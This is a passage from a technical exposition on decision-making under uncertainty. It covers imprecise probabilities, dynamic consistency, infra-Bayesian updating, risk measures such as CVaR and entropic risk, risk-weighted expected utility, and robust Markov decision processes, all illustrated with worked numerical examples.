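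Under the worst-case expected value rule, the bet is now worth 0, so the agent exchanges it for 0.4. An agent that foresees this exchange would pay up to 0.1 not to hear the message, since it will end up with 0.4 if it hears the message and with a bet worth 0.5 if it doesn't. An agent with a single probability never pays to avoid free information, because such information can't lower the expected value of its choices, as I. J. Good showed in 1967.

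The philosopher Roger White, who revived interest in dilation with a similar puzzle in 2010, thinks it is a sign that sets of probabilities are a bad model of belief. If the agent knows that it will have a range from 0 to 1 after either message, he argues, it should have that range already. But the message is evidence about X for anyone with an opinion about Y. Someone who thinks Y lands heads 90% of the time should become 90% confident in heads on X after learning that the coins match. The agent has no such opinion, so it can't tell whether the message makes heads on X more or less likely.

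The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that the agent's beliefs after the two messages differ in a way that their ranges don't show. Heads on X is likely after a match exactly when *q* is high, and after a mismatch exactly when *q* is low. After a match, the worst case is therefore a coin Y that always lands tails, and after a mismatch it is one that always lands heads. Y cannot have both biases, yet an agent that exchanges the bet after either message is guarding against one after a match and the other after a mismatch.

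### Two bets and a missed profit

A series of choices can cause trouble even if no evidence arrives between them. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines someone offering an agent two bets in quick succession on whether it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The agent knows beforehand that it will get both offers and that its opinion about rain won't change between them. Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5, so Elga holds that a perfectly rational agent will never refuse both.

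An agent with a single probability of rain passes this test. It accepts A if that probability is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, so it always accepts at least one. Suppose instead that the agent's probability of rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Taken alone, bet A's expected value is between −5 and 12.5, and bet B's is between −7.5 and 10. A permissive rule such as E-admissibility allows the agent to refuse A and then refuse B. Levi accepted that consequence, but Elga thinks it is absurd.

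Elga considers several ways for the agent to avoid refusing both bets. If it bets according to the midpoint of its range, 0.45, it accepts both, but it also has to value a 100-dollar ticket on rain at exactly 45 dollars. Elga sees no reason for someone who accepts such precise prices to object to precise probabilities. The agent could instead narrow its range to between 0.6 and 0.8 when it refuses A, so that it will then want B, but refusing a bet gives it no evidence about the weather.

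The agent could also judge whole plans together. Taking both bets is worth 5 whatever the weather and refusing both is worth 0, so refusing both is dominated and any sensible rule rejects it. Elga objects that once an agent that cares only about money has refused A, accepting or refusing B has the same consequences as if nobody had ever offered A. He sees no reason why the agent should be free to refuse B in one case but not the other, and he considers a bare rule against breaking plans about as compelling as a rule against breaking mirrors. Defenders of *resolute choice*, the view that a rational agent should sometimes follow its plan even when it would now prefer not to, reply that agents who do so achieve more of what they want.

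The worst-case expected value rule does not need such a commitment here. Chandler points out in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that the value of taking bet A depends on what the agent will do about bet B. Mahtani (2016) calculates the values in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*. If the agent has taken A, it will take B, because both bets together give a sure 5 while A alone has a worst-case expected value of −5. If it has refused A, it will refuse B, because B alone has a worst case of −7.5 and refusing it gives 0. An agent that looks ahead can see that accepting A leads to 5 and refusing A leads to 0, so it accepts both bets.

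In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defend the worst-case rule against Elga, who conceded the point in a correction. Bradley and Steele (2014) go further in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* and argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong.

Looking ahead works only if the agent can predict its own later choice, and rules that permit several options don't settle that choice. Mahtani argues that the problem is more general, because an agent with a range of probabilities will bet unstably and so can't rely on such predictions. This worry is weaker for an agent that always applies the same rule to a stored range of probabilities.

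The coins are a harder case for the worst-case rule. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepts that the rule escapes his original argument but notes that it can require an agent to pay to avoid relevant information, a result he credits to Teddy Seidenfeld. The agent pays because it foresees that it will exchange the bet if it hears the message, and it can't prevent this. If it could commit to a whole plan, it would lose nothing by hearing the message, because it could plan to keep the bet after either message, and that plan is worth 0.5.

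### When updating agrees with the best plan

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if it later carries out the plan it judged best earlier, whatever it has observed in between. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, study when an agent that updates every distribution and then plans for the worst case will behave in this way. (They call this property time consistency and use the other term for a related condition on all of the agent's preferences.)

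They begin with a case like this, in which following the updated choice is clearly worse than keeping the original plan. A machine is faulty with probability exactly 2/3, and the agent must declare it faulty or sound, losing 1 if it is wrong. A warning light is either red or green, but the agent has no idea how the light relates to faults. The best plan is to declare the machine faulty whatever the light shows, for an expected loss of 1/3. Once the agent sees the light, though, every probability of a fault from 0 to 1 is possible. Tossing a fair coin then has the best worst case, with an expected loss of 1/2. The agent knows before it looks that either colour will make it abandon the better plan.

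Grünwald and Halpern explain the reversal by imagining two games against a bookie who wants the agent to lose. In one, the bookie chooses a distribution from the credal set before anyone sees the message, so the agent's best strategy is the plan it judged best at the start. In the other, the bookie chooses after seeing the message and can pick a different distribution for each possible message, so the agent's best strategy is to update every distribution and plan for the worst case. The message can make the agent worse off in this second game because the bookie learns from it too.

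Most agents don't face a bookie, but the two games still show what each method protects against. Coin Y's bias was fixed before anyone announced whether the coins matched, and nobody changes it afterwards. This resembles the first game, so the agent should keep its bet. An agent has more reason to update if it faces an opponent who can respond to the message.

Repeated experience is also evidence against the updated range. An agent that plays the coin game many times will report a range from 0 to 1 after every message, but X will land heads in about half of the rounds. Grünwald and Halpern call an update rule *calibrated* if the set of probabilities it gives matches the set that holds across all the observations leading to that report. In the coin game, updating on the message is not calibrated, but ignoring it and reporting a probability of exactly one half is.

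They also prove a condition under which updating always agrees with a best prior plan. Suppose the agent takes the probabilities of the messages from one distribution in the credal set and, for each message, takes the updated distribution from any member of the set. The condition, which Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider named *rectangularity*, is that the set already contains every distribution built this way. The worst case can then differ from message to message even before any message arrives, so the bookie gains nothing by waiting. Every choice rule that is best after updating is therefore also a best prior plan. If every distribution in the set also gives every message a positive probability, every best prior plan is best after updating.

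An agent can become dynamically consistent by adding the missing combinations to make its credal set rectangular, but this can discard what it knows. In the coin game, the agent would have to add a distribution in which X lands tails after either a match or a mismatch, which means giving up its knowledge that X is fair. The bet on X would then have a worst case of 0 from the start, so the agent would take the 0.4 before hearing anything.

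Rectangularity is sufficient but not necessary for an agent's updated choices to agree with its best plan. The grid agent's credal set is not rectangular, yet the two agree because a prior storm probability of 0.4 is the worst case for its choice after either barometer reading.

Another theorem by Grünwald and Halpern gives a condition under which the agent can safely ignore a message. For every probability that the set allows for the quantity at stake, the set must contain a distribution with that probability in which the message is irrelevant. The coins meet this condition, because X always has a probability of one half and the message is irrelevant if Y is also fair. The machine meets it too, because the warning light might be unrelated to faults.

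Sometimes the best plan uses the message without updating on it. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide the car. The contestant may then switch to the remaining closed door. The contestant doesn't know how the host chooses between the other two doors when the car is behind door 1, so after updating, the probability that the car is behind door 1 could be anything from 0 to 1/2.

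Always switching is the best plan, and it fails only a third of the time. Grünwald and Halpern then increase the loss for a contestant who switches and loses from 1 to 1.1. Always switching is still the best plan, with an expected loss of 0.37. A contestant who ignores the host and sees no reason to risk the extra loss stays with door 1, for an expected loss of 0.67. One who updates and plans for the worst case switches with a probability of 48%, for an overall expected loss of 0.52.

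### Carrying forward what did not happen

An agent could avoid these reversals by following a complete plan written at the start, but the plan would have to cover every possible history of observations, and the number of histories grows too quickly. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning agents that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, has an update rule that leads to the same choices without listing every history. After each observation, the agent updates its beliefs but also records how well its plan would have done if it had observed something else.

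*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for problems with finitely many outcomes. Its basic unit is a probability distribution μ with a weight λ ≥ 0 and an offset *b* ≥ 0. If *f* gives the agent's payoff for each history, the unit assigns *f* the value λ*E*_μ[*f*] + *b*. An *infradistribution* is, for this purpose, a set of such units, and the agent values *f* at the lowest of their values. An ordinary credal set is the special case in which every weight is 1 and every offset is 0.

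Let *L* be 1 in the histories that fit the new observation and 0 in the others, and let *g* be the payoff of the agent's plan. To update a unit, the agent keeps only the part of λμ that fits the observation and adds λ*E*_μ[(1 − *L*)*g*] to the offset. The added term is the part of the plan's expected value that came from histories the observation rules out.

In the coin game, the agent plans to keep the bet after either message. If it hears that the coins match, it needs to track only the two extreme biases of coin Y, since every other bias is a mixture of those two.

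| Coin Y | Weight on a match with X heads | Weight on a match with X tails | Offset | Keep the bet | Take 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always tails | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Always heads | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If Y always lands tails, a match means X also landed tails and the bet has lost. But the bet would have won if the coins had differed, which had a probability of one half, so the offset is 0.5. If Y always lands heads, the bet would have lost if the coins had differed, so the offset is 0. Keeping the bet is worth 0.5 in both rows, while exchanging it guarantees only 0.2. The agent therefore keeps the bet, as it planned, and has no reason to pay to avoid the message.

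The rule works in general because, under each unit, a payoff *f* has the same value after the update as a plan that pays *f* if the observation occurs and *g* if it does not had before the observation. Both values are λ*E*_μ[*Lf*] + λ*E*_μ[(1 − *L*)*g*] + *b*. The lowest values over the set are therefore also equal, so whatever was best in the original plan is still best after the update.

The agent then rescales the results so that a constant payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a constant payoff of 1 is worth 1. In the coin game, this doubles the two values to 1 and 0.4 without changing their order. If the set contains only one distribution, every option receives the same offset, so the offset can't affect the choice, and after rescaling the procedure is ordinary Bayesian updating.

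### The price of keeping to the plan

The agent's choice now depends on events that it knows did not happen. Suppose the agent would instead have received 0.4 automatically if the coins had differed. Both offsets would then be 0.2. After a match, keeping the bet would guarantee only 0.2 and exchanging it would guarantee 0.4, so the agent would exchange it. Only the payoff in a branch that did not occur has changed, while the message, the two options and everything the agent knows about the coins are the same as before.

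Elga's objection to following plans also applies here. An agent that cares only about what it will receive from now on has no obvious reason to consider what it would have received otherwise. The guarantee of 0.5 is also only an average over both messages, so once the coins have matched, the bet might have no chance of winning. In the table, the hypothesis under which the bet has already lost doesn't count against keeping it, because that hypothesis comes with a large offset from the other branch. This may be acceptable for a small bet, but it is harder to accept if the loss in the branch that occurred is irreversible.

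The best argument for keeping the plan is its average payoff over many rounds. Whatever the bias of coin Y, an agent that always keeps the bet receives 0.5 a round, while one that exchanges it after every message receives 0.4. This argument depends on the agent being right about how the messages arise. If someone offered the exchange only after a match, and always used a coin Y that lands tails, the agent that keeps its bet would lose every time it was offered the exchange.

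The update rule also requires the agent to know *g*, so it must have some idea of what it would have done after observations it never made, and what the result would have been. The original plan does not cover unexpected offers, and the rule does not say how to revise that plan. The agent's choices also depend on when it starts. A second agent with the same credal set, switched on just after the announcement that the coins match, would have no offsets to carry forward, so it would take the 0.4 while the first agent kept the bet.

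## Measuring extreme losses and paying to avoid them

An agent can know the probabilities well and still have reason to worry about rare, large losses. Suppose it faces a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units this year and otherwise loses nothing. Long records support the 1% estimate, so the agent has a single probability distribution. It can insure against the loss for a premium of 15 units. Without insurance, its expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units, which is less than the premium, so an agent that minimises expected loss declines the insurance.

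Banks have long used another measure, *value at risk*. The 95% value at risk is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with a probability of at most 5%. Without insurance, the agent loses nothing 99% of the time, so its 95% value at risk is zero. With insurance, it loses 15 for certain, so its value at risk is 15. An agent that minimises value at risk therefore declines the insurance too, and would do so at any premium, even if the possible loss were a million. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, warn that value at risk can miss very large losses beyond the threshold in this way.

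*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average loss in a chosen worst fraction of cases, here the worst 5%. The agent's year can be treated as 100 equally likely scenarios, one of which contains the loss of 1,000. The worst 5% are that scenario and four others with no loss, so CVaR without insurance is 1,000/5, or 200. With insurance it is 15, so an agent that minimises CVaR insures.

CVaR is sometimes described as the average loss when the loss exceeds value at risk. This agrees with the definition above if losses vary continuously, but in this example it gives 1,000, because value at risk is zero and the only loss above zero is 1,000. The correct calculation includes just enough of the no-loss outcome to make up the worst 5%. In the words of *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk*, it "splits the atom" of probability at zero loss.

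Such lumpy distributions are common because agents often work from a list of scenarios. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev extended CVaR to them in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, and showed that linear programming can handle many large problems. The method uses the formula CVaR = min over *c* of {*c* + *E*[max(*L* − *c*, 0)]/α}, where *L* is the loss and α is the fraction of worst cases. We can think of *c* as a reserve and the second term as a penalty for losses that exceed it. With α = 0.05, a reserve of 0 gives 10/0.05 = 200, and a reserve of 100 gives 100 + 9/0.05 = 280. The minimum is 200, as before.

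CVaR is a poor sole criterion because it leaves out everything outside the tail. An agent that only minimised CVaR would refuse an even chance of losing 1 or winning a million, since the worst 5% of cases all lose 1. A designer can instead cap CVaR and have the agent minimise expected loss within that cap, or give CVaR some weight alongside expected loss. In the insurance example, the agent insures if CVaR has any weight above 2.6%.

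### Insurance and ordinary expected utility

Buying insurance for more than the expected loss is consistent with expected utility theory. Suppose an agent has a wealth of 1,050, its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, and it can pay a premium of 15 to insure against a 1% chance of losing 1,000. Going without insurance reduces its expected utility by 0.01 × log(1,050/50), or 0.030. Paying the premium reduces it by log(1,050/1,035), or 0.014, so the agent insures. It would pay up to 31.5, because the loss would leave it with only 50 units, and each unit matters more when it has few. With the same utility function and a wealth of 10,000, it would pay at most about 10.5, so it would decline the insurance at a premium of 15.

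This explanation depends on how the agent values money. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak contrasts two people who both prefer a sure $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first but would rather be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory can account for Bob's preference only by assuming that he, like Alice, values the second $50 less than the first.

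Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich or poor they were. Expected utility theory can explain this by saying that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that this explanation also implies they would refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount of money, which few people would do.

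### Giving more weight to worse outcomes

Buchak's alternative, *risk-weighted expected utility*, uses a function *r* alongside probabilities and utilities. As in the Choquet integral, the calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each successive improvement, but the agent weights each improvement by *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. For two outcomes with utilities *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂, where *p* is the probability of the better one, the value is *u*₁ + *r*(*p*)(*u*₂ − *u*₁). If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r* is convex, so that it rises faster as *p* approaches 1, the agent gives more weight to worse outcomes than expected utility does.

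With *r*(*p*) = *p*² and utility equal to money, going without insurance is worth −1,000 + 0.99² × 1,000, or −19.9. Insuring is worth −15, so the agent insures even though it values every unit of money equally. Squaring the probability is equivalent to valuing an act by the average of the worse result in two independent tries. The chance of at least one loss in two tries is 1.99%, which gives the same value of −19.9.

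*Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) explains that an outcome's weight in Buchak's theory depends on both its own probability and the probability of getting something strictly better. CVaR fits the same pattern. An agent that minimises CVaR over the worst 5% has a function *r* that stays at 0 until *p* reaches 0.95 and then rises linearly to 1. At *p* = 0.99, *r* equals 0.8, which gives −1,000 + 800 = −200.

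Buchak's rule also accounts for a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Yet they also prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Under expected utility theory, if winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires 0.1*u*($5 million) to be greater than 0.11*u*($1 million) and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utilities satisfy both. But an agent that follows Buchak's rule with *r*(*p*) = *p*² and utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million has both preferences. It values the first pair at 0.02 and 0.0121, and the second pair at 1 and 0.9901.

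The main objection concerns choices made over time. Suppose the payoff in the second Allais choice depends on a draw from 100 tickets. The lottery pays $5 million on tickets 1 to 10, nothing on ticket 11 and $1 million on the rest. Before choosing, the agent can learn whether the ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, the lottery gives a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which the agent values at 1.65, so it will choose the lottery over the sure $1 million. If it isn't, both options pay $1 million.

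An agent that foresees this knows that hearing the news means ending up with the lottery, which it now values less than the sure $1 million. It will refuse the information even if someone offers it a small payment to accept. But it could have taken the payment, heard the news and kept the sure $1 million, and been better off. The philosopher Rachael Briggs uses a case of this kind to argue that Buchak's agents choose dominated strategies. The agent that paid not to hear whether two coins matched had a similar problem, but it had a range of probabilities, whereas this agent knows every probability exactly.

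Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, replies that the answer depends on what an agent is. If it is a series of selves that each choose separately, the present self can't make the later self keep the sure money, so the better strategy was never an option. If it is a single agent that lasts through time, it should choose a strategy and stick to it, and will then take both the payment and the sure money. She accepts that anyone who both insists on looking ahead and thinks it irrational to end up with a dominated strategy must reject her theory.

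The reply shows that the theory is consistent. But unlike an agent that maximizes ordinary expected utility, an agent that follows the theory must still either turn down free information or be able to keep to a plan that it will later want to abandon.

Richard Pettigrew objects that Buchak's agents are poor at estimating what their acts are worth. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², an agent assigns a value of 25 to a bet that pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads, and the same value to a bet that pays 100 if it lands tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the squared errors of these two values add up to 6,250, compared with 5,000 if the agent had valued both bets at 50. Buchak answers that the agent is ranking acts, not forecasting their results, and that it cares more about errors when the result is bad. She concedes that we can't then describe the agent as simply trying to estimate values accurately.

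Another difficulty is that an agent's choices can depend on whether it evaluates decisions separately or together. Suppose an agent with *r*(*p*) = *p*² faces 1,000 independent copies of the insurance choice. If it evaluates them one at a time, it buys every policy and pays 15,000 in total. If it evaluates them together, the good and bad results largely even out, so going without any insurance is worth about −11,800 and the agent declines all the policies. Its designer therefore has to specify which choices it should evaluate together.

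### Why diversification can look dangerous

Suppose a company runs two machines, each with an independent 4% chance of a failure that costs 1,000. Each machine has a 95% value at risk of zero. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so together they have a value at risk of 1,000. If the company splits one machine's work between two half-sized machines, each of which would cost 500 if it failed, its value at risk is 500. Moving that work back to one full-sized machine reduces the value at risk to zero, so a manager who had to keep it at zero would have to concentrate the risk.

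CVaR doesn't penalise the company for spreading its risk. Over the worst 5% of cases, a single full-sized machine has a CVaR of 800. With two full-sized machines, both fail in 0.16% of cases, and exactly one fails in the rest of the worst 5%. Their combined CVaR is therefore (0.0016 × 2,000 + 0.0484 × 1,000)/0.05, or 1,032, which is less than the 1,600 from adding their separate CVaRs. Two half-sized machines have a CVaR of 516, compared with 800 for one full-sized machine.

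Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four conditions that a measure of risk should meet. If ρ(*L*) is the risk of a loss *L*, the conditions are:

- If one position never loses more than another, its risk is no higher.
- Adding a sure loss of *c* to a position raises its risk by exactly *c*.
- Multiplying a position by a positive number multiplies its risk by the same number.
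- The risk of two positions together is at most the sum of their separate risks, or ρ(*L* + *L*′) ≤ ρ(*L*) + ρ(*L*′).

A measure that meets all four conditions is *coherent*. CVaR is coherent, but value at risk is not, because it can fail the last condition. It meets that condition when all the losses follow a joint normal distribution and the level is above 50%, because value at risk is then the average loss plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. This exception is little use to an agent guarding against rare disasters, since losses from such disasters seldom follow a normal distribution.

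These conditions have a practical meaning in terms of the *acceptance set*, the set of positions a supervisor considers acceptable as they stand. The risk of any other position is the smallest amount of capital that would make it acceptable. Under value at risk, a position is acceptable if it ends in a loss at most 5% of the time, so the uninsured agent needs no capital. Under CVaR, a position is acceptable if it does not lose money on average over its worst 5% of outcomes, so the same agent needs 200.

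Suppose that combining two acceptable positions always gives another acceptable position. Then the fourth condition holds. If one position needs 200 in capital and another needs 300, the two together need at most 500, because each is acceptable with its own capital added and so their combination is too. The acceptance set for value at risk lacks this property, since each of the two machines is acceptable alone but the pair is not.

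The third condition is more doubtful. Under a coherent measure, an acceptable position remains acceptable when it is a thousand times larger. Föllmer and Weber find this questionable, and their doubt makes sense if selling a large position would move the market, or if a large enough loss would bankrupt its owner. They prefer *convex* risk measures, which drop the third condition and require only that a weighted average of two acceptable positions is acceptable.

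### Tail risk as a worst case over distributions

CVaR also equals the largest expected loss over a credal set, which contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as it was under the original distribution. When α is 5%, the limit is 20 times.

We can see why with the 100 equally likely scenarios. Under this limit, an opponent who wants to make the expected loss as large as possible can raise a scenario's probability from 1% to at most 20%. Giving the five worst scenarios 20% each leaves none for the other 95, so the expected loss is the average loss in the worst five, which is CVaR. Any other permitted distribution moves probability from these five to scenarios that are no worse, so its expected loss can't be higher.

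In the insurance example, the opponent raises the chance of losing 1,000 from 1% to 20%, for an expected loss of 200. So an agent that knows the chance is 1% and minimises CVaR makes the same choice as an agent that knows only that the chance is between 0 and 20% and uses the worst-case expected value rule. More generally, Föllmer and Weber report that, under mild technical conditions, every coherent measure is the largest expected loss over some set of distributions.

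If the second agent learns that the chance of loss is exactly 1%, only the first will still insure. A designer can combine both kinds of caution by computing CVaR for every distribution in a credal set and taking the worst value. For instance, if the chance of loss might be as high as 3%, the worst CVaR is 600.

The result also shows how far optimising CVaR protects an agent against a faulty model. Dietterich's *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence* lists it among existing ways for an AI system to plan around errors in its models, because acting conservatively leaves room for them. With α at 5%, the agent allows for its model understating the chance of a disaster by a factor of up to 20. It gets no protection from a disaster that its model treats as impossible, because 20 times zero is still zero.

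### A penalty for distance from the model

CVaR puts no penalty on distributions within the limit and excludes all others. *Entropic risk* allows any distribution but subtracts a penalty that grows with the distribution's distance from the agent's reference model. It is the largest value of *E*_Q[*L*] − *H*(*Q*|*P*)/γ over all distributions *Q*, where *P* is the reference model, *H* is relative entropy and γ is a positive number that sets the agent's caution. Hansen and Sargent use the same penalty in their version of variational preferences.

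This maximum, the entropic risk, equals log(*E*[exp(γ*L*)])/γ. In the insurance example with γ = 0.001, it is 17.0, so the agent insures. The maximizing distribution gives the loss a probability of 2.67%, which makes the expected loss 26.7, and subtracting the penalty of 9.7 leaves 17.0. With γ = 0.0005, the entropic risk is 12.9 and the agent declines. The entropic risk approaches the expected loss of 10 as γ approaches zero, and the full loss of 1,000 as γ grows without limit.

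Entropic risk is convex but not coherent, because it grows faster than the size of a position. With γ = 0.001, doubling the possible loss to 2,000 raises the entropic risk from 17.0 to 61.9, whereas CVaR doubles. This addresses Föllmer and Weber's complaint about very large positions. But the combined entropic risk of two independent positions is the sum of their separate risks, so an agent that adds more independent risks of the same size doesn't reduce its entropic risk per position.

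An expected-utility maximiser with an exponential utility function would make the same choices. We can therefore describe the same agent either as averse to large losses under a known model or as worried that the model is wrong, and we can't tell which from its choices alone. The agent also has Rabin's problem. With γ = 0.001, it refuses a bet with an even chance of losing 1,000 or winning any amount, because the loss term alone, exp(1)/2, is greater than 1. An agent with *r*(*p*) = *p*² that values each unit of money equally would accept the bet if the prize were above 3,000.

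### What protection costs

The agent pays 15 units a year to avoid an expected annual loss of 10, so insurance has a net cost of 5 units a year on average. The most the agent would pay depends heavily on how it measures risk.

| Measure or rule | Highest premium the agent would pay |
|---|---|
| 95% value at risk | 0 |
| Expected loss | 10 |
| Entropic risk, γ = 0.001 | 17.0 |
| Risk-weighted utility, *r*(*p*) = *p*² | 19.9 |
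| Logarithmic utility, wealth of 1,050 | 31.5 |
| CVaR over the worst 5% | 200 |

Minimising CVaR could therefore lead an agent to pay 20 times its expected loss. How much it would pay depends on α. For any α of at least 1%, CVaR here is 10/α, so at a premium of 15 the agent insures if α is below two thirds. An agent that averaged over the worst half of cases would still insure, but would pay at most 20. A designer who picks 5% out of habit may make the agent buy far more protection than its owner wants.

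An insurer can profitably sell this protection for 15 because it pools many risks. With 1,000 independent customers, the CVaR of its total payout is about 17 per customer, and with 10,000 it is about 12. An agent that faces thousands of small independent risks is in the insurer's position, so it should measure the CVaR of their total. Buying protection against each one separately would cost far more than the risk justifies.

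Pooling fails when the losses happen together. If one storm would hit all 10,000 customers at once, CVaR stays at 200 per customer, and an insurer that holds capital against that loss will charge more. The transmission lines in the grid example posed the same danger of simultaneous losses.

### Estimating a tail from few records

All these figures rely on the 1% chance of a loss being right, and the probability of a rare loss is hard to estimate. Suppose the agent has only 100 past years to learn from. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains a loss, in which case the agent estimates a CVaR of zero and declines to insure. There is a 26% chance that at least two of them do, in which case it estimates 400 or more, at least double the true figure of 200.

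A single record can also change the CVaR estimate a lot. Suppose an agent has 1,000 records and discovers that the worst loss was a million, not 1,000. Its 95% value at risk doesn't change, but its CVaR over the worst 5% rises by 999,000/50, or 19,980. Statisticians traditionally call an estimate robust if a small change in the data can't move it much, and by that standard value at risk is robust and CVaR isn't. Föllmer and Weber point out that CVaR is supposed to respond to the tail. They also describe newer definitions of robustness that give extreme values more weight when measuring how much the data has changed. In 2014, Volker Krätschmer, Alexander Schied and Henryk Zähle proposed one such index of robustness, on which CVaR gets the highest possible score.

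Forecasts of CVaR are also harder to check than forecasts of value at risk. An agent can compare rival forecasts of a measure against results if the measure has a scoring rule that gives the true value the best average score. Value at risk has such a rule, but CVaR on its own does not. The only coherent measures that have one are *expectiles*, which balance the average amount by which losses exceed a figure against the average amount by which they fall short of it. Tilmann Gneiting has argued that a measure can't be tested properly without such a rule, though Föllmer and Weber note that other researchers disagree.

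*Distributionally robust optimisation* is meant to allow for these errors when the agent chooses. The agent builds a credal set around the distribution it estimated from data and applies the worst-case expected value rule. For example, after 100 years without a loss, the agent could include every chance of loss up to the 95% confidence limit of 2.95%. The largest expected loss is then 29.5, so the agent insures. After 199 years without a loss, the limit falls below 1.5% and the agent stops insuring.

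The worst case depends on the shape of the set as well as its size. If the agent can only reweight its records, as with CVaR, 100 records without a loss give a worst case of zero. An alternative is to consider every distribution within a chosen *Wasserstein distance* of the records. This distance measures how much probability has to move and how far. Moving 2% of the probability from no loss to a loss of 1,000 gives a distance of 0.02 × 1,000, or 20. An agent with a limit of 20 therefore considers an expected loss of 20 possible and insures, but with a limit of 14 it would decline. This method can include disasters missing from the records, though someone has to justify the limit.

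Machine learning has a similar difficulty with rare cases. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020), Shiori Sagawa and colleagues trained large neural networks to minimise their loss on whichever group of examples they handled worst. This alone did little to improve results for those groups on new data. A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, rare ones included, so its training loss on the worst group falls to nearly zero, leaving little to correct, even when its loss on new cases from that group remains high. When the researchers also kept the networks from fitting the training data so closely, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points over standard training across three tasks.

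## Planning many steps ahead with uncertain dynamics

Most of the choices so far have stood alone, but many decisions change the situation in which the agent makes its next one. The standard model for this is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in some state, here meaning its present situation, and takes an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state and action. A *policy* gives an action for every state. The agent wants the policy with the highest expected total reward, where each reward is usually multiplied by a *discount factor* λ, between 0 and 1, for every step the agent has to wait for it.

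Suppose the grid agent looks after a transformer that is either working or broken each day. A working transformer earns 10 a day at full load and 7 at half load. Repairing a broken one takes a day and costs 10, after which it works again. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent has long records at half load, where the transformer breaks down on 10% of days. It has only a short record at full load, from which it estimates 20%. If both figures are right, the total discounted reward starting from a working transformer is 69.5 for always running at full load and 56.0 for always running at half load, so the agent chooses full load.

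Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warn that the best policy can be very sensitive to transition probabilities, which agents often estimate badly. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows only that the probabilities for each state *s* and action *a* lie in a set *P*(*s*, *a*). For example, suppose the chance of a breakdown at full load is between 5% and 40%. Half load would be better if the true chance were above about 31%.

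### One round of robust value iteration

The agent can plan for the worst case by solving the *robust Bellman equation*, in which *V*(*s*) is the value of being in state *s* and *r* is the reward:

*V*(*s*) = maxₐ min over *p* in *P*(*s*, *a*) of Σ *p*(*s*′)[*r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + λ*V*(*s*′)], summing over the possible next states *s*′.

In *robust value iteration*, the agent starts with any guess at the values and repeatedly puts them into the right-hand side to get better ones. If it starts from zero, the first round gives only the immediate rewards, which are 10 for a working transformer and −10 for a broken one.

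In the second round, the agent first finds the worst probabilities for each action. A broken transformer is worth less than a working one, so the worst case at full load is a 0.4 chance of a breakdown. Full load is then worth 10 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), or 11.8. Half load has a known breakdown chance of 0.1 and is worth 7 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10), or 14.2. The agent then chooses half load, so the new value of a working transformer is 14.2. The new value of a broken one is −10 + 0.9 × 10, or −1.

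*Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) proved that each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most λ. Here the error falls from 56 to about 0.1 within 60 rounds. The values settle at 56.0 for a working transformer and 40.4 for a broken one, and the agent runs at half load every day. If the chance of a breakdown at full load is 0.4, this policy is worth 8.9 more than always running at full load. If the estimate of 0.2 was right, it is worth 13.5 less.

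Iyengar builds each set from data by including every distribution whose relative entropy from the observed frequencies is below a threshold. The threshold is inversely proportional to the number of observations. If the agent saw four breakdowns in 20 days at full load, the 95% set contains breakdown probabilities from 0.05 to 0.39, close to the range above. With 40 breakdowns in 200 days, the set would range from 0.15 to 0.26, and the agent would choose full load. But an agent that always runs at half load never collects the other 180 days of full-load data.

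A separate 95% confidence set for each state and action doesn't give 95% confidence in the whole model. With 100 independent sets, the chance that all of them contain the true values is 0.6%. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) instead build one confidence region for all the unknown parameters together. At the confidence level the agent chose, their policy does at least as well as its calculated worst case.

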